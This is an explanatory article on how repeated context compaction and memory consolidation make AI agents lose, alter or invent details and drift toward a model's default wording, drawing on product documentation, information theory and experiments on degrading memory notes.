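# How repeated summarization and context compaction distort an AI agent's memory

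## How agents compress, rewrite and reuse their memory

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reading each result before choosing the next action. The model learns nothing permanent as it works, so whatever it uses at a given step has to be in the text it receives at that step. The maximum length of that text, called the context window, is measured in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than an English word. Anthropic says its current Claude models accept up to a million tokens.

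Agents that work for days or months accumulate more text than any context window can hold. The usual remedy is to summarize the older text, have the agent continue from the summary, and later summarize that summary together with whatever has happened since. This is the job of the harness, the software that assembles the model's prompt, runs its tools and manages its memory. Researchers have only recently begun to study how far the text drifts over many such rewrites, and whether the drift changes how the agent behaves or describes itself.

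### One agent, Monday to Friday

Suppose a small company asks an agent to move its billing code to a new payment provider, and the job takes five days. By the third day, the context window holds a system prompt (standing instructions about behavior and tools), the company's own instruction file, some notes from earlier sessions, and the conversation so far, including every file the agent has opened and every error message it has received. The conversation grows fastest. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, the system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, the project instructions 1,800 and the notes 680, while reading a single source file adds 2,400.

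A raw record, the complete word-for-word log of the week, may exist outside the context window. None of it reaches the model unless the harness or the agent fetches a piece. Some users keep no such log. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting for Codex, the company's coding agent, that saves either all session transcripts or none.

Agents store notes from earlier sessions in memory files. Claude Code has one called MEMORY.md, where the agent records build commands, patterns it has noticed and mistakes to avoid. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file when a session starts.

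A self-description is any stored text in which an agent states its character, values, habits or history. The billing agent might have one line among its notes: "I tend to skip the slow tests, so run them before reporting a fix." A personal assistant that runs for a year may have a whole file. The text can be in the system prompt, in a memory file, or only in the conversation, and its location determines which process can rewrite it.

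### Compaction

Compaction replaces an agent's long working history with a shorter text from which the agent continues. When the history passes a length threshold, the harness sends it to a compactor, which is usually the agent's own model with a special prompt but can be a simpler rule.

Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, describe compaction as a function in which the model reads the old history with an instruction attached and outputs the new history. If C is the compactor, N₁ the first stretch of work and N₂ the next, then the first summary is S₁ = C(N₁) and the second is S₂ = C(S₁ + N₂), so the function takes in its own earlier output. Each application of C is one pass. Unless the agent goes back to the raw record or its files, it can use only what the successive summaries have kept of its earlier work.

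*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), a tutorial for developers, shows two successive summaries from one run. An agent processes five customer-support tickets, with the threshold set very low, at 5,000 tokens, so that compaction happens early. The input passes 5,000 tokens on the seventh turn. The harness lets the pending tool calls finish, then prompts the same model for a summary. The model produces 758 tokens, and the next turn starts with an input of only 2,087. This first summary records that John Williams reported tracking number 1Z856942470332 as invalid, and that Alex Jones received a Yellow Widget Lite instead of a Green Device Max.

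Eight turns later the harness compacts again. The model's output is longer this time, at 1,027 tokens, but most of it covers the newer tickets. Williams's entry has been cut to "tracking number reported invalid", without the number, and both product names are gone. The loss did no harm because the agent had already finished those tickets, and it went on to complete all five. Navid reports that compaction saved about a third of the tokens and preserved quality. The comparison is loose because the run without compaction handled different tickets.

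A higher threshold means fewer compaction passes, but each pass has to compress more text. In the runs that Cim and colleagues timed, a threshold of 16,000 tokens led to 15 passes, while a threshold of 96,000 led to only two. Summary length grew far more slowly than input length. The models wrote about 980 tokens from an input of 2,000 and about 3,000 from an input of 98,000, so the summary fell from 48% of the original length to 3%. Asking for a "very detailed" summary barely helped on long inputs. These were open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters working on encyclopedia questions and long dialogues, so the exact ratios may not apply to large commercial models.

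### What current products do

Anthropic offers compaction to developers who build agents on its API. The version described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, from the first half of 2026, runs at 150,000 tokens by default, and the threshold can't be set below 50,000. Its default prompt states that the summary will replace the history and calls for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention side constraints, which are a user's standing instructions about how a task may be done, such as asking before deleting. The longer prompt that Navid suggests for ordinary chats does include the user's constraints and preferences, along with any promises made to the user. Developers can also replace the default prompt entirely with their own.

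By November 2026 Anthropic was encouraging developers to use a newer form of compaction, in which the application can request a summary at any time. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says that recent turns can be kept word for word while the summary covers only the earlier ones.

Claude Code compacts automatically as the context window nears its limit, at a point that depends on the model and the user's settings. Its summary keeps the user's requests and intent, key technical concepts, the files involved with important snippets, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. According to Anthropic, the system prompt doesn't change because it is not part of the message history. Claude Code also rereads the main project instructions and MEMORY.md from disk. Rules attached to particular folders or file types are summarized with the rest of the conversation, because they entered it when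 the agent opened a matching file. They return in full only when the agent opens such a file again. Compaction therefore preserves the exact wording of a self-description in the system prompt, but not of one that the agent gave only in conversation.

Codex users can set the token limit that triggers compaction; otherwise, the model's default applies. A sample configuration from OpenAI sets the limit at 64,000 tokens for a 128,000-token context window. Codex is open source, and it uses a built-in prompt to have the model write a summary for another model that will resume the task, including progress and key decisions. The harness then rebuilds the context window from the initial context, recent user messages and this summary.

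Unlike all of these, OpenAI's API compacts the context once it reaches a threshold set by the developer and returns an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "not intended to be human-interpretable". Outsiders cannot read what the compaction kept, so they can only test how the agent behaves afterwards.

Harnesses can also let the agent save information before compaction. Inspect, a testing harness from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compacts by default at 90% of the context window. If the agent has a memory tool, Inspect warns the model beforehand so it can save information there.

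### Consolidation across sessions

Consolidation rewrites stored memories from several episodes into general notes or lessons for future sessions, whereas compaction serves a task in progress. In an example from the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), an agent has three records of a user correcting a date format, on January 5, January 12 and February 1. It consolidates them into a single record that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY.

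The new note generalizes from the records behind it, and it would read the same whether it was based on three corrections or thirty. In another of Du's examples, a customer-service agent that has handled hundreds of returns might infer that customers who received damaged goods within seven days are "eligible for express replacement". This goes further, turning records of what the company did into a statement of what customers are entitled to. An agent could likewise record two skipped tests as a habit of its own.

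Du reports that most current systems consolidate memory using hand-written rules or periodic summarization with a model, and judges both "fragile and hard to validate". An error in consolidation also lasts longer than one in compaction, because the harness can load the consolidated note into every later session. The system can either add the new note beside the old records or overwrite an existing entry, which is called in-place rewriting. If it overwrites the entry and keeps no raw record, nobody can later check what the note was based on.

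### Four kinds of change

A rewritten text can differ from its source by omission, alteration, invention or a change of emphasis. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes real runs in which a summary sent an agent off course. In one case of omission, an agent was looking for a first name that fitted a puzzle and had three candidates. It had partly verified Tom and still had to check Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian, and the agent never returned to Tom, which was the correct answer.

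In a coding task, the user wanted calls to a function removed from one file and kept in another. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. This error is an alteration, because the summary kept the instruction but changed its content.

Invention adds something to the text that the history does not support. A third agent had identified an 18-inch-tall sideshow performer as Tom Thumb, but after compaction its summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead. Chen and colleagues call the name fabricated. Jeffrey Hudson was a real seventeenth-century English court dwarf, famous for being about that height as a boy, so the compactor may well have drawn the name from the model's general knowledge.

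A summary can mislead through its emphasis even when every sentence is true. If the billing agent's week consisted of forty routine edits and one bad failure, a summary that spends half its length on the failure gives a wrong idea of the week. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide for developers, lists details being "dropped or misweighted" among the drawbacks of summarizing. Emphasis is harder to score than omission because a researcher has to decide how much weight each detail should have had. Chen and colleagues have no category for misplaced emphasis.

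In one study, omission accounted for roughly 90% of failures. The study tested two open models, of 9 and 36 billion parameters, on coding and web-research benchmarks. It counted only changes that derailed a task, so the figure would not include an invented detail that the agent never needed.

The kind of distortion also depends on the kind of compactor. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a rule that replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder, and OpenAI's guide describes one that keeps only the last few turns. Because such rules don't write summaries, they cannot misstate or invent facts. They do omit information, often abruptly, and they favor recent events.

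### The transmission chain

Psychologists studied repeated retelling long before AI agents existed. In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a method he called serial reproduction, in which one person reads a story and later writes it down from memory, the next person reads only that version and does the same, and so on. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story whose events and logic were strange to his English participants. As such stories passed from person to person, they became shorter and more conventional. Participants dropped unfamiliar and supernatural parts or turned them into something ordinary, and they added connections that made the plot easier to follow.

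Researchers now call this design a transmission chain. They can send two kinds of content down the same chain and compare retention, the share of tracked items still present after one or more passes. They can also start chains from very different texts and see whether these end up alike. If they do, the shared end state is called an attractor. With language models, each link is a fresh call that gives the model the previous version and an instruction to retell or summarize it. Researchers can easily run such chains many times from the same starting text, which helps them separate a steady tendency from chance.

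An agent that summarizes its own summaries works much like a transmission chain, in which each version is made from the one before. The difference is that the agent's next summary, S₂ = C(S₁ + N₂), also draws on new material, N₂. As in Bartlett's experiments, whatever one version leaves out is missing from the next, and a mistake looks like any other sentence to whoever reads it.

But new material keeps arriving, and it could either speed up the loss of early details or help repair it. Judging by Cim and colleagues' results, the summary hardly gets longer, so new material competes with old for space, and an early detail may disappear faster than it would in a chain without new material. Right after compaction, though, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the session's most recently modified files, so the agent may notice if the code contradicts the summary. If a raw record survives, the agent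 may also catch other errors there, provided something prompts it to look.

The links also differ. Bartlett's participants wrote from memory after a delay, while a compactor has its source in front of it, so it loses detail by selecting badly or misreading rather than forgetting. His participants were also different people with their own leanings, while an agent often uses the same model for every pass, so any leaning that model has will push in the same direction each time. Its summaries can still vary. When Cim and colleagues gave a model the same history ten times, the summaries differed in length and content, and the differences tended to grow with longer histories.

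The largest difference from Bartlett's chains, where nobody acted on the story, is that an agent acts between summaries. The coding agent that read "remove the function everywhere" removed it, and a later summary could then report the removal accurately.

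## The view that losses and errors accumulate with every rewrite

The simplest account of repeated summarization is that an agent's memory gets worse with each rewrite, because omissions and mistakes carry over into every later version. Du calls this "summarization drift" and gives the example of a user who says on the first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction survives one round of compression but is gone by the third, and the agent calls the database. The example is an illustration, although Du says it mirrors reported problems with deployed chatbots and coding assistants. A theorem also supports the view, as do experiments in which agents did worse after updating their notes many times.

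### Why lost information cannot come back

The theorem is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It concerns mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let H be the agent's original history, S₁ a summary of it, and S₂ a summary that the model writes from S₁ alone. Then

I(H;S₂) ≤ I(H;S₁).

Suppose the company in the billing example chose a refund window of 30, 60, 90 or 120 days, and that all four are equally likely to someone who hasn't seen the conversation. The choice carries two bits of information. If the first summary records only that the window is "two months or less", two possibilities remain and one bit is lost. A second summary written from the first can keep or lose the remaining bit, but it can't recover the lost one. The model might write "30 days" because that is a common policy,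 and it might be right, but it would be guessing.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ConCise*, apply the inequality to each step in a chain of summaries. They must assume that the agent never sees the same fact again, which is often false for a coding agent that reopens its files. The argument also fails unless each summary depends on the history only through the previous summary. *H-Mem+* (2026) points out that separate prompts that each summarize the original source do not meet this condition. A second summary of the source can contain something the first left out.

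Most agents don't go back to the raw record, because doing so is slow and expensive. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that Codex, Claude Code and four other agents build each compaction on the previous summary. They calculate that a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history by Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write, which would make an agent unusable if it did this for every query.

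Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, observe that lossy compaction can turn two different histories into the same summary. If the user set a retry limit of seven in one history and five in the other, and both become "the user set a retry limit", the summary no longer shows which limit the user set. The compactor also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. According to *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), summaries tend to drop details that later questions often depend on, including exact values, units, timestamps, negations and rejected options.

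None of this proves that a memory must decay, because the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so a summary can pass on everything it received. *MaxIM* (2026) shows that if each update loses at most ε bits of relevant information, then t updates lose at most tε. It also shows that if the memory has room for everything relevant, some way of updating it loses nothing. The theory establishes that lost details stay lost, but only experiments can show how quickly real compactors lose them.

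### How small losses add up

If each detail survives a compaction pass with probability p, independently of earlier passes, it survives n passes with probability pⁿ. A compactor that keeps nine out of ten details at each pass would therefore keep about a third of them after ten passes (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

The oldest details are the most likely to be lost because they have been through the most passes. If the agent picks up the same number of details before each of the ten passes, it still has 59% of the total at the end, including 90% of the newest batch but only 35% of the first. These early losses are a problem because instructions and design decisions often come at the start of a job.

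Independence is a doubtful assumption. A detail that has survived three passes is probably one that the compactor tends to keep, so it will probably survive the fourth. Suppose half the details survive each pass with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.81. The average for the first pass is still 0.9, but after ten passes 51% of the details remain, including 90% of the first half and 12% of the second. Losses then slow down, as they would if the text were converging on a stable form. The calculation also assumes that the agent never consults the raw record.

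### Measured losses

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) provides a baseline for how much information a single compression loses. Zahn and Chana gave Claude 2,000 made-up pharmacology facts, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to target TGT-017. With every fact in the context window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all queries correctly. They then had Claude compress the facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, a ratio of 36.7, and asked about 20 facts chosen at random. Claude answered 40% correctly, said it no longer had the information for the other 60%, and gave no wrong answers.

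This failure omits details without inventing any, which is less dangerous because an agent that knows a detail is missing can look for it. But made-up compound numbers give a model little to guess from, so the result may not carry over to familiar material.

The 40% figure is probably too high. It comes from one run with 20 queries, and a 3,000-character summary has fewer than four characters for each of the 800 facts it would have to contain. When Zahn and Chana repeated the test with four models, none scored above 5% at 20-fold compression. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero at every compression ratio from fivefold to 20-fold, all lower than 36.7-fold.

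Telling the compactor what its summary will be used for does not necessarily help. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context and told Anthropic's compaction service that they would use the result only to check whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for this kind of check, did much better, so the compactor had lost far more than the length of its summary required.

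Zahn and Chana tracked how many of 20 project constraints, each mentioned once by a user in a long conversation, survived repeated passes. Averaged over five runs, 91% remained after one pass, 62% after two and 46% after three. Dividing each figure by the one before shows that the three passes kept 91%, 68% and 74% of the constraints still present, so the losses compounded, but not at a constant rate.

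*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes an agent that read a long document in chunks and repeatedly overwrote its memory with a new summary. At the end it recalled 33% to 56% of twelve facts scattered through the document, and it did worst when it compacted most often. A version that could retrieve the original text recalled about 95%. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested older models, mostly on repeated translation, and found more distortion after more rounds.

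Other agents lose much less. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that most models working on data analysis kept 92–100% of their computed values after every rewrite of their memory. A few results the agent has just calculated are much easier to keep than 2,000 unrelated measurements, so no single survival rate describes compaction in general.

### Lessons that stop helping

Agents store lessons as well as facts. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence that consolidated lessons get worse with rewriting. Most of its tests use puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. The solver sees pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to new grids. Each rule changes certain objects, such as the largest one or those inside a frame,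 for example by recoloring or moving them. The agent's memory is a list of strategies in plain English.

The main experiment starts from 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved with 100% accuracy without any memory. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the correct solutions and had it write strategy notes in one of two ways. In the one-pass condition, it saw all the puzzles together and wrote its notes in a single update. In the streamed condition, it updated its notes after each puzzle and went through the set ten times. The model then retried the same 19 puzzles using its notes. It solved 18 with the one-pass notes, but its accuracy fell to about 54% with the streamed notes, or 10 of the 19 in the count for the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results section gives it as the accuracy.) Both sets of notes came from the same correct solutions, so the difference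 must come from how the model updated them.

One run with 19 puzzles and ten rounds ended with a single strategy in memory. The strategy was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 then attempted a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one color. It followed the strategy and produced an empty grid. Without the strategy, it got all ten test grids right.

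The headline result is less dramatic when the experiment is repeated. Over ten complete runs on the 19 puzzles, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass notes and 55.8% with streamed notes, with a standard deviation of seven to eight points in each case. One-pass notes still did better, but they no longer look harmless. Part of the fall from 100% may be a selection effect, because a set of puzzles that a model solved perfectly will include some it solved by luck.

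A larger set of 33 puzzles has a better baseline. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each puzzle in at least five of ten runs, averaging 58.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 55.1% after one round of streamed updates and to 38.5% after ten.

GPT-5.4's overall success rate changed little after the first round, but its results on individual puzzles changed a lot. It now failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The notes had made it more reliable on the puzzles they suited and unable to solve the rest. By the tenth round, it could solve only 20 puzzles, and those only about 64% of the time.

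Stronger models show the same pattern when they manage their own memory. Zhang and colleagues ran four of them in OpenCode, a coding agent, and let them inspect, revise or delete any note. Each score below is a percentage of 50 problems.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

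All four models improved at first, peaked between step 32 and step 128, and then declined. GPT-5.5 gained only one problem before losing six, while Claude Sonnet 5 still finished ahead of where it started. Picking the best checkpoint afterwards exaggerates any decline, because a peak is usually partly luck. But two of the models lost 22 points, which is probably too much for luck alone to explain.

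Prompt length does not explain the decline. When Zhang and colleagues padded prompts with other puzzles to around 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points. They also tested seven published memory systems, and each declined from its peak in at least one setting.

### How the notes go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms: the model groups experiences that don't belong together, omits the conditions under which lessons apply, and fits its notes too closely to a narrow run of examples.

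The model often misgrouped examples when it had to consolidate eight new ones at every step. In one case, a note about framed objects picked up instructions from two other puzzle types, to look for a matching shape outside the frame and to mark the center of its twin inside. No puzzle in the set combined them. When the model could choose what to store, it eventually collected clean examples of all six puzzle types, but only after 71 steps and 568 examples. Under forced consolidation, it has to combine examples before it reaches that point.

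The loss of conditions is easiest to see in the wording of the notes. One note, about puzzles that change the largest object, originally gave "max size" as an example of what to measure. After 50 rewrites, the instruction was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying the attribute. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, lessons about picking up and placing objects misled the agent when it had to clean the object first.

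When Zhang and colleagues fed the model puzzles of one type over and over, it overfit. It still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

One note on framed objects shows how new material pushes out old. The first version included instructions for mirroring the objects inside the frame if needed. A later version replaced mirroring with recoloring, and the last version replaced recoloring with moving the objects. The general procedure remained in every version.

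Emphasis drifted as well. After GPT-5-nano, a small model, had updated a set of notes on household tasks 200 times, 21 of the 38 notes contained an instruction always to light objects with the desk lamp, which mattered in only 8 of the 48 test tasks. The notes no longer included a useful shortcut, that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. GPT-5.4 had written the original version. The largest model that used these notes completed 41 of the 48 tasks with that version, 22 with the final version, and 19 with no notes.

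In a run where GPT-5.4 could also see its failed attempts, two of the five final notes described a rule for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, but no puzzle used such a rule. The model had inferred it from a recurring fragment of its own faulty code.

### Which part of the update does the damage

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and varied what it could see or edit when it updated its notes.

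| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes in place | 43.2% |
| Added notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, without editing them | 64.0% |
| Added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

Without any memory, the model scored 38.6%. Stored experience helped more when the model had processed it less.

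Zhang and colleagues conclude that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single component, but their own figures make this doubtful. Forbidding edits while leaving the old notes visible gained 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs of the default method. Hiding the old notes gained another 20. The larger problem seems to be that faulty old notes influence the new ones. This applies particularly to frequent updates. Hiding the old notes slightly reduced accuracy when the model updated after every eight puzzles instead of every one.

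The comparison with raw records also needs correcting, because the 76.6% comes from records that contain the solution code. Raw records in ordinary language scored 70.4%, about the same as notes that the model wrote once, without seeing earlier notes, and never revised. Compressing an experience once may therefore do little damage, and nearly all the damage may come from what the model does afterwards. This supports the accumulation view more strongly than Zhang and colleagues claim.

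More updates also meant lower accuracy. With in-place rewriting, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it consolidated 400 puzzles one at a time, 47.8% in batches of eight and 59.0% in batches of 32. Within a run, though, accuracy did not fall steadily. With one puzzle per update, it was 51.8% after 100 steps, 41.0% after 200 and 43.2% after 400. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, the second 200 steps should have lowered accuracy as much as the first 200, but the test showed no further drop.

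### Collapse in a single step

A memory can lose most of its contents in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites all its notes at each step. At step 60 the notes ran to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same agent scored with no notes.

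This case comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, and a single case doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Another occurred in a run on household tasks by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, when GPT-5-nano merged 50 notes, about 48,500 characters, into a single note of 1,960 characters. Three models of different sizes then completed 6 to 13 fewer of the 48 tasks. All three still did better than with no notes, and the memory began growing again at the next update.

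Sudden collapses don't fit a model in which a constant share of the information survives each rewrite. An agent might go through a hundred rewrites with hardly any loss and then lose nearly everything in the next one. Average retention per rewrite would be a poor guide to the risk of running such an agent for a long time.

### Useful notes and accurate notes

Nearly all the evidence about consolidation measures whether notes help an agent complete a task, not whether they are faithful to their source. The strategy that made the model fail the single-color puzzle accurately described puzzles with frames, but the model applied it where it didn't belong. A memory can also lose details harmlessly, like the tracking number in Navid's tutorial.

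The usefulness of a note also depends on how the model treats it. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the solver's prompt, accuracy with ten-round notes rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt told the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. The notes were no more accurate than before, so the gain came from making the model rely on them less.

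Puzzle strategies and household tips are also easier to check than much of an agent's memory, because a bad one eventually produces a wrong answer. If the billing agent's note "I tend to skip the slow tests" turned into "I am careless" over a dozen rewrites, the agent's benchmark scores might not change. A researcher would have to compare the note with the raw record to detect that kind of drift.

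## The view that repeated rewriting settles on the model's own defaults

A second view holds that each rewrite pulls the text a little toward what the model tends to write anyway, and that further rewrites hardly change it once it gets there. For example, a note that reads "I tend to skip the slow tests" could turn into "I am careless" over a dozen rewrites. The accumulation view explains why the note lost detail, but not why it changed in that particular direction. If the second view is right, an agent's memory would eventually stop deteriorating, but it would resemble the model's usual writing more than the events behind it.

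The two views imply different outcomes for texts that start out different. If chance errors accumulate, the texts should stay different or drift further apart. If the model's own tendencies dominate, the texts should grow more alike, and someone who knew the model well could predict the results.

### Why a chain of learners ends at its prior

The mathematics comes from research on how languages change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed iterated learning, in which each learner picks up a language from sentences that the previous learner produced, then produces sentences for the next. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible language a probability before the learner has heard anything. The learner then combines the prior with the evidence, using Bayes' rule:

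P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a language, d is the set of sentences, and P(h|d), the posterior, is the probability of the language given the sentences. Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a language, so it covers biases of any origin, not only conscious beliefs.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner samples from the posterior, choosing a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chance of finding a given language far down the chain equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. If the learners' languages already follow the prior, their sentences follow P(d), and sampling from the posterior gives back the prior, because the sum of P(h|d)P(d) over all possible d is P(h). The prior is therefore a stable end state, and a standard result about such chains guarantees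 that they approach it. The first learner's language loses its influence because the prior is applied again at every link. Passing on more sentences slows the process but doesn't change the end state.

Learners who always choose the most probable language can exaggerate the prior. Suppose two languages describe half of all objects in the same way, each learner hears one description of one object, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. If the prior favors the first language by 60 to 40, a long chain of learners who choose each language in proportion to its probability will speak the first 60% of the time. By Griffiths and Kalish's formulas, learners who always pick the most probable language will speak it about 95% of the time, because they choose it whenever a description fits both languages equally well. A prior of 51 to 49 would give the same 95%.

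The proof requires that all learners share one prior and that each learn only from the one before. Every language must also be reachable from every other. If the chain could enter several languages but never leave them, it would get stuck in one, and the starting point would affect which one. The chain also must not alternate between languages at regular intervals.

An agent that uses the same model and prompt for every pass roughly meets the first condition, but it violates the second whenever it takes in new material or rereads the raw record. If a harness switched between compactors with different biases, the strongest biases might prevail, since *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that "extremists win" in mixed chains of simulated learners.

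### A note with two possible words

A made-up example shows how quickly a starting point can lose its influence. Suppose a note in an agent's memory describes the agent as either "hasty" or "cautious", and the model repeatedly rewrites the note using only the previous version. Each rewrite changes "hasty" to "cautious" with probability 0.2 and "cautious" to "hasty" with probability 0.05.

In the long run, the changes in the two directions balance. If x is the share of notes that read "hasty", then 0.2x = 0.05(1 − x), so x is 20%. Griffiths and Kalish's formulas for two states also give the path to that value. If x₀ is the share at the start, the share after n passes is

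xₙ = 0.2 + (x₀ − 0.2) × 0.75ⁿ

where 0.75 is 1 − 0.2 − 0.05.

| Passes | "Hasty", if the first note was "hasty" | "Hasty", if the first note was "cautious" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 5 | 39% | 15% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% |

After ten passes, the starting note has less than 6% of its original influence (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). A reader who finds the word "cautious" at that point learns almost nothing about the first note. The 20% depends only on how often the model swaps one word for the other.

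Across many agents, the share of "cautious" notes settles, but each note keeps switching between "cautious" and "hasty". On average, a note stays "cautious" for 20 passes and "hasty" for five. If the model never changed "cautious" back to "hasty", every note would eventually become "cautious" and stay that way.

### Going back to the original

Now suppose the model writes every note from the raw record, which shows a hasty agent, but mistakenly writes "cautious" with probability 0.2. The first note and the hundredth each have an 80% chance of reading "hasty". The model is still biased toward "cautious", but the bias doesn't accumulate because no note is based on an earlier one.

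Occasionally re-reading the raw record also keeps the note from becoming independent of it, however many passes follow. Suppose that on a random fifth of the passes, the harness supplies the raw record instead of the previous note. In the long run, the note reads "hasty" 50% of the time if the record shows a hasty agent and 12.5% of the time if it shows a cautious one.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested a similar change with real models. The agents played small text games whose rules they had to work out. In one condition, eight agents played in a chain, one life each. Each agent left the next a note of up to 300 characters, based on the previous note and its own life. These chains learned less than a single agent that played eight lives and remembered them all.

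Liu then let each writer also read the full record of every earlier life, but kept the same limit on the note. In the games where the chains had lost most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the stronger models. Notes by GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, included 47% of a game's rules, up from 24%. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. Most of the damage came from summarizing summaries, as in the two-word example. However, Liu's games do not show whether the notes drifted toward what the models would write by default.

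### Whether language models behave like the learners in the proof

Repeated rewriting may settle on a language model's defaults even though the model is not an ideal Bayesian learner. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) points to simulations in which learners that do not use Bayes' rule behave much like those that do, because they also learn and reproduce information imperfectly. It also cites an experiment by Kalish and colleagues (2007) in which people passed a relationship between two quantities along a chain. Whatever the starting relationship, people had turned it into a straight rising line within one to four generations.

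*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses such chains to measure a model's prior, which works if a chain ends at the learner's prior. In one task, the model is given the number of heads in ten coin tosses and predicts the number in 100. A computer then simulates ten tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, and the result becomes the model's next input. The chains ended near all heads or all tails, which suggests that the model's prior favors completely biased coins.

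Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a more mundane explanation. A model that repeats the proportion it has seen will predict 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing seven in ten. Chance then moves the count up and down until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. A chain that starts at seven heads ends at all heads 70% of the time, so the result depends on the starting count and does not reveal a prior.

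GPT-4o-mini behaved this way in Cui and Yu's tests. Two Claude models and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every starting point, as the proof shows samplers must, and on a question about life expectancy all the models did. These models date from 2024, but their check is useful for any chain. An end state is good evidence of a model's default only if chains with different starting points reach it.

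### A hundred chains of a hundred steps

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed ordinary prose through 100-step chains using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 100 separate chains for each starting text. At every step, they instructed the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

Study 1 began with an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in it. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details remained in a text of about 50 words, and nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps. When they asked the model to present the final text to a human reader, it restored none of the lost details.

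This leveling off is weak evidence of a default, because losses also slow down when some details last longer than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, and the city council survived in half of them. Half of the hedges, such as a budget being "likely to increase", were lost after one step, and half of the quotes and percentages were lost within three. This ranking is rough, because it rests on a single story with one place name, one organization and two hedges.

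Study 2 is better evidence for a default, because it varied the starting point. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, in tones from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". The texts scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of expressed certainty. After 100 steps, all ten averaged close to 4.4. The hedged texts became more certain and the emphatic ones less so, and the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6. Accumulating losses alone would not push texts in opposite directions toward the same value.

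The final texts still differed slightly depending on how they began. Texts that began on the assertive side ended at 4.54, and those that began hedged ended at 4.29. Some chains may have reached wording that no later step changed, which would permanently preserve a little of the original.

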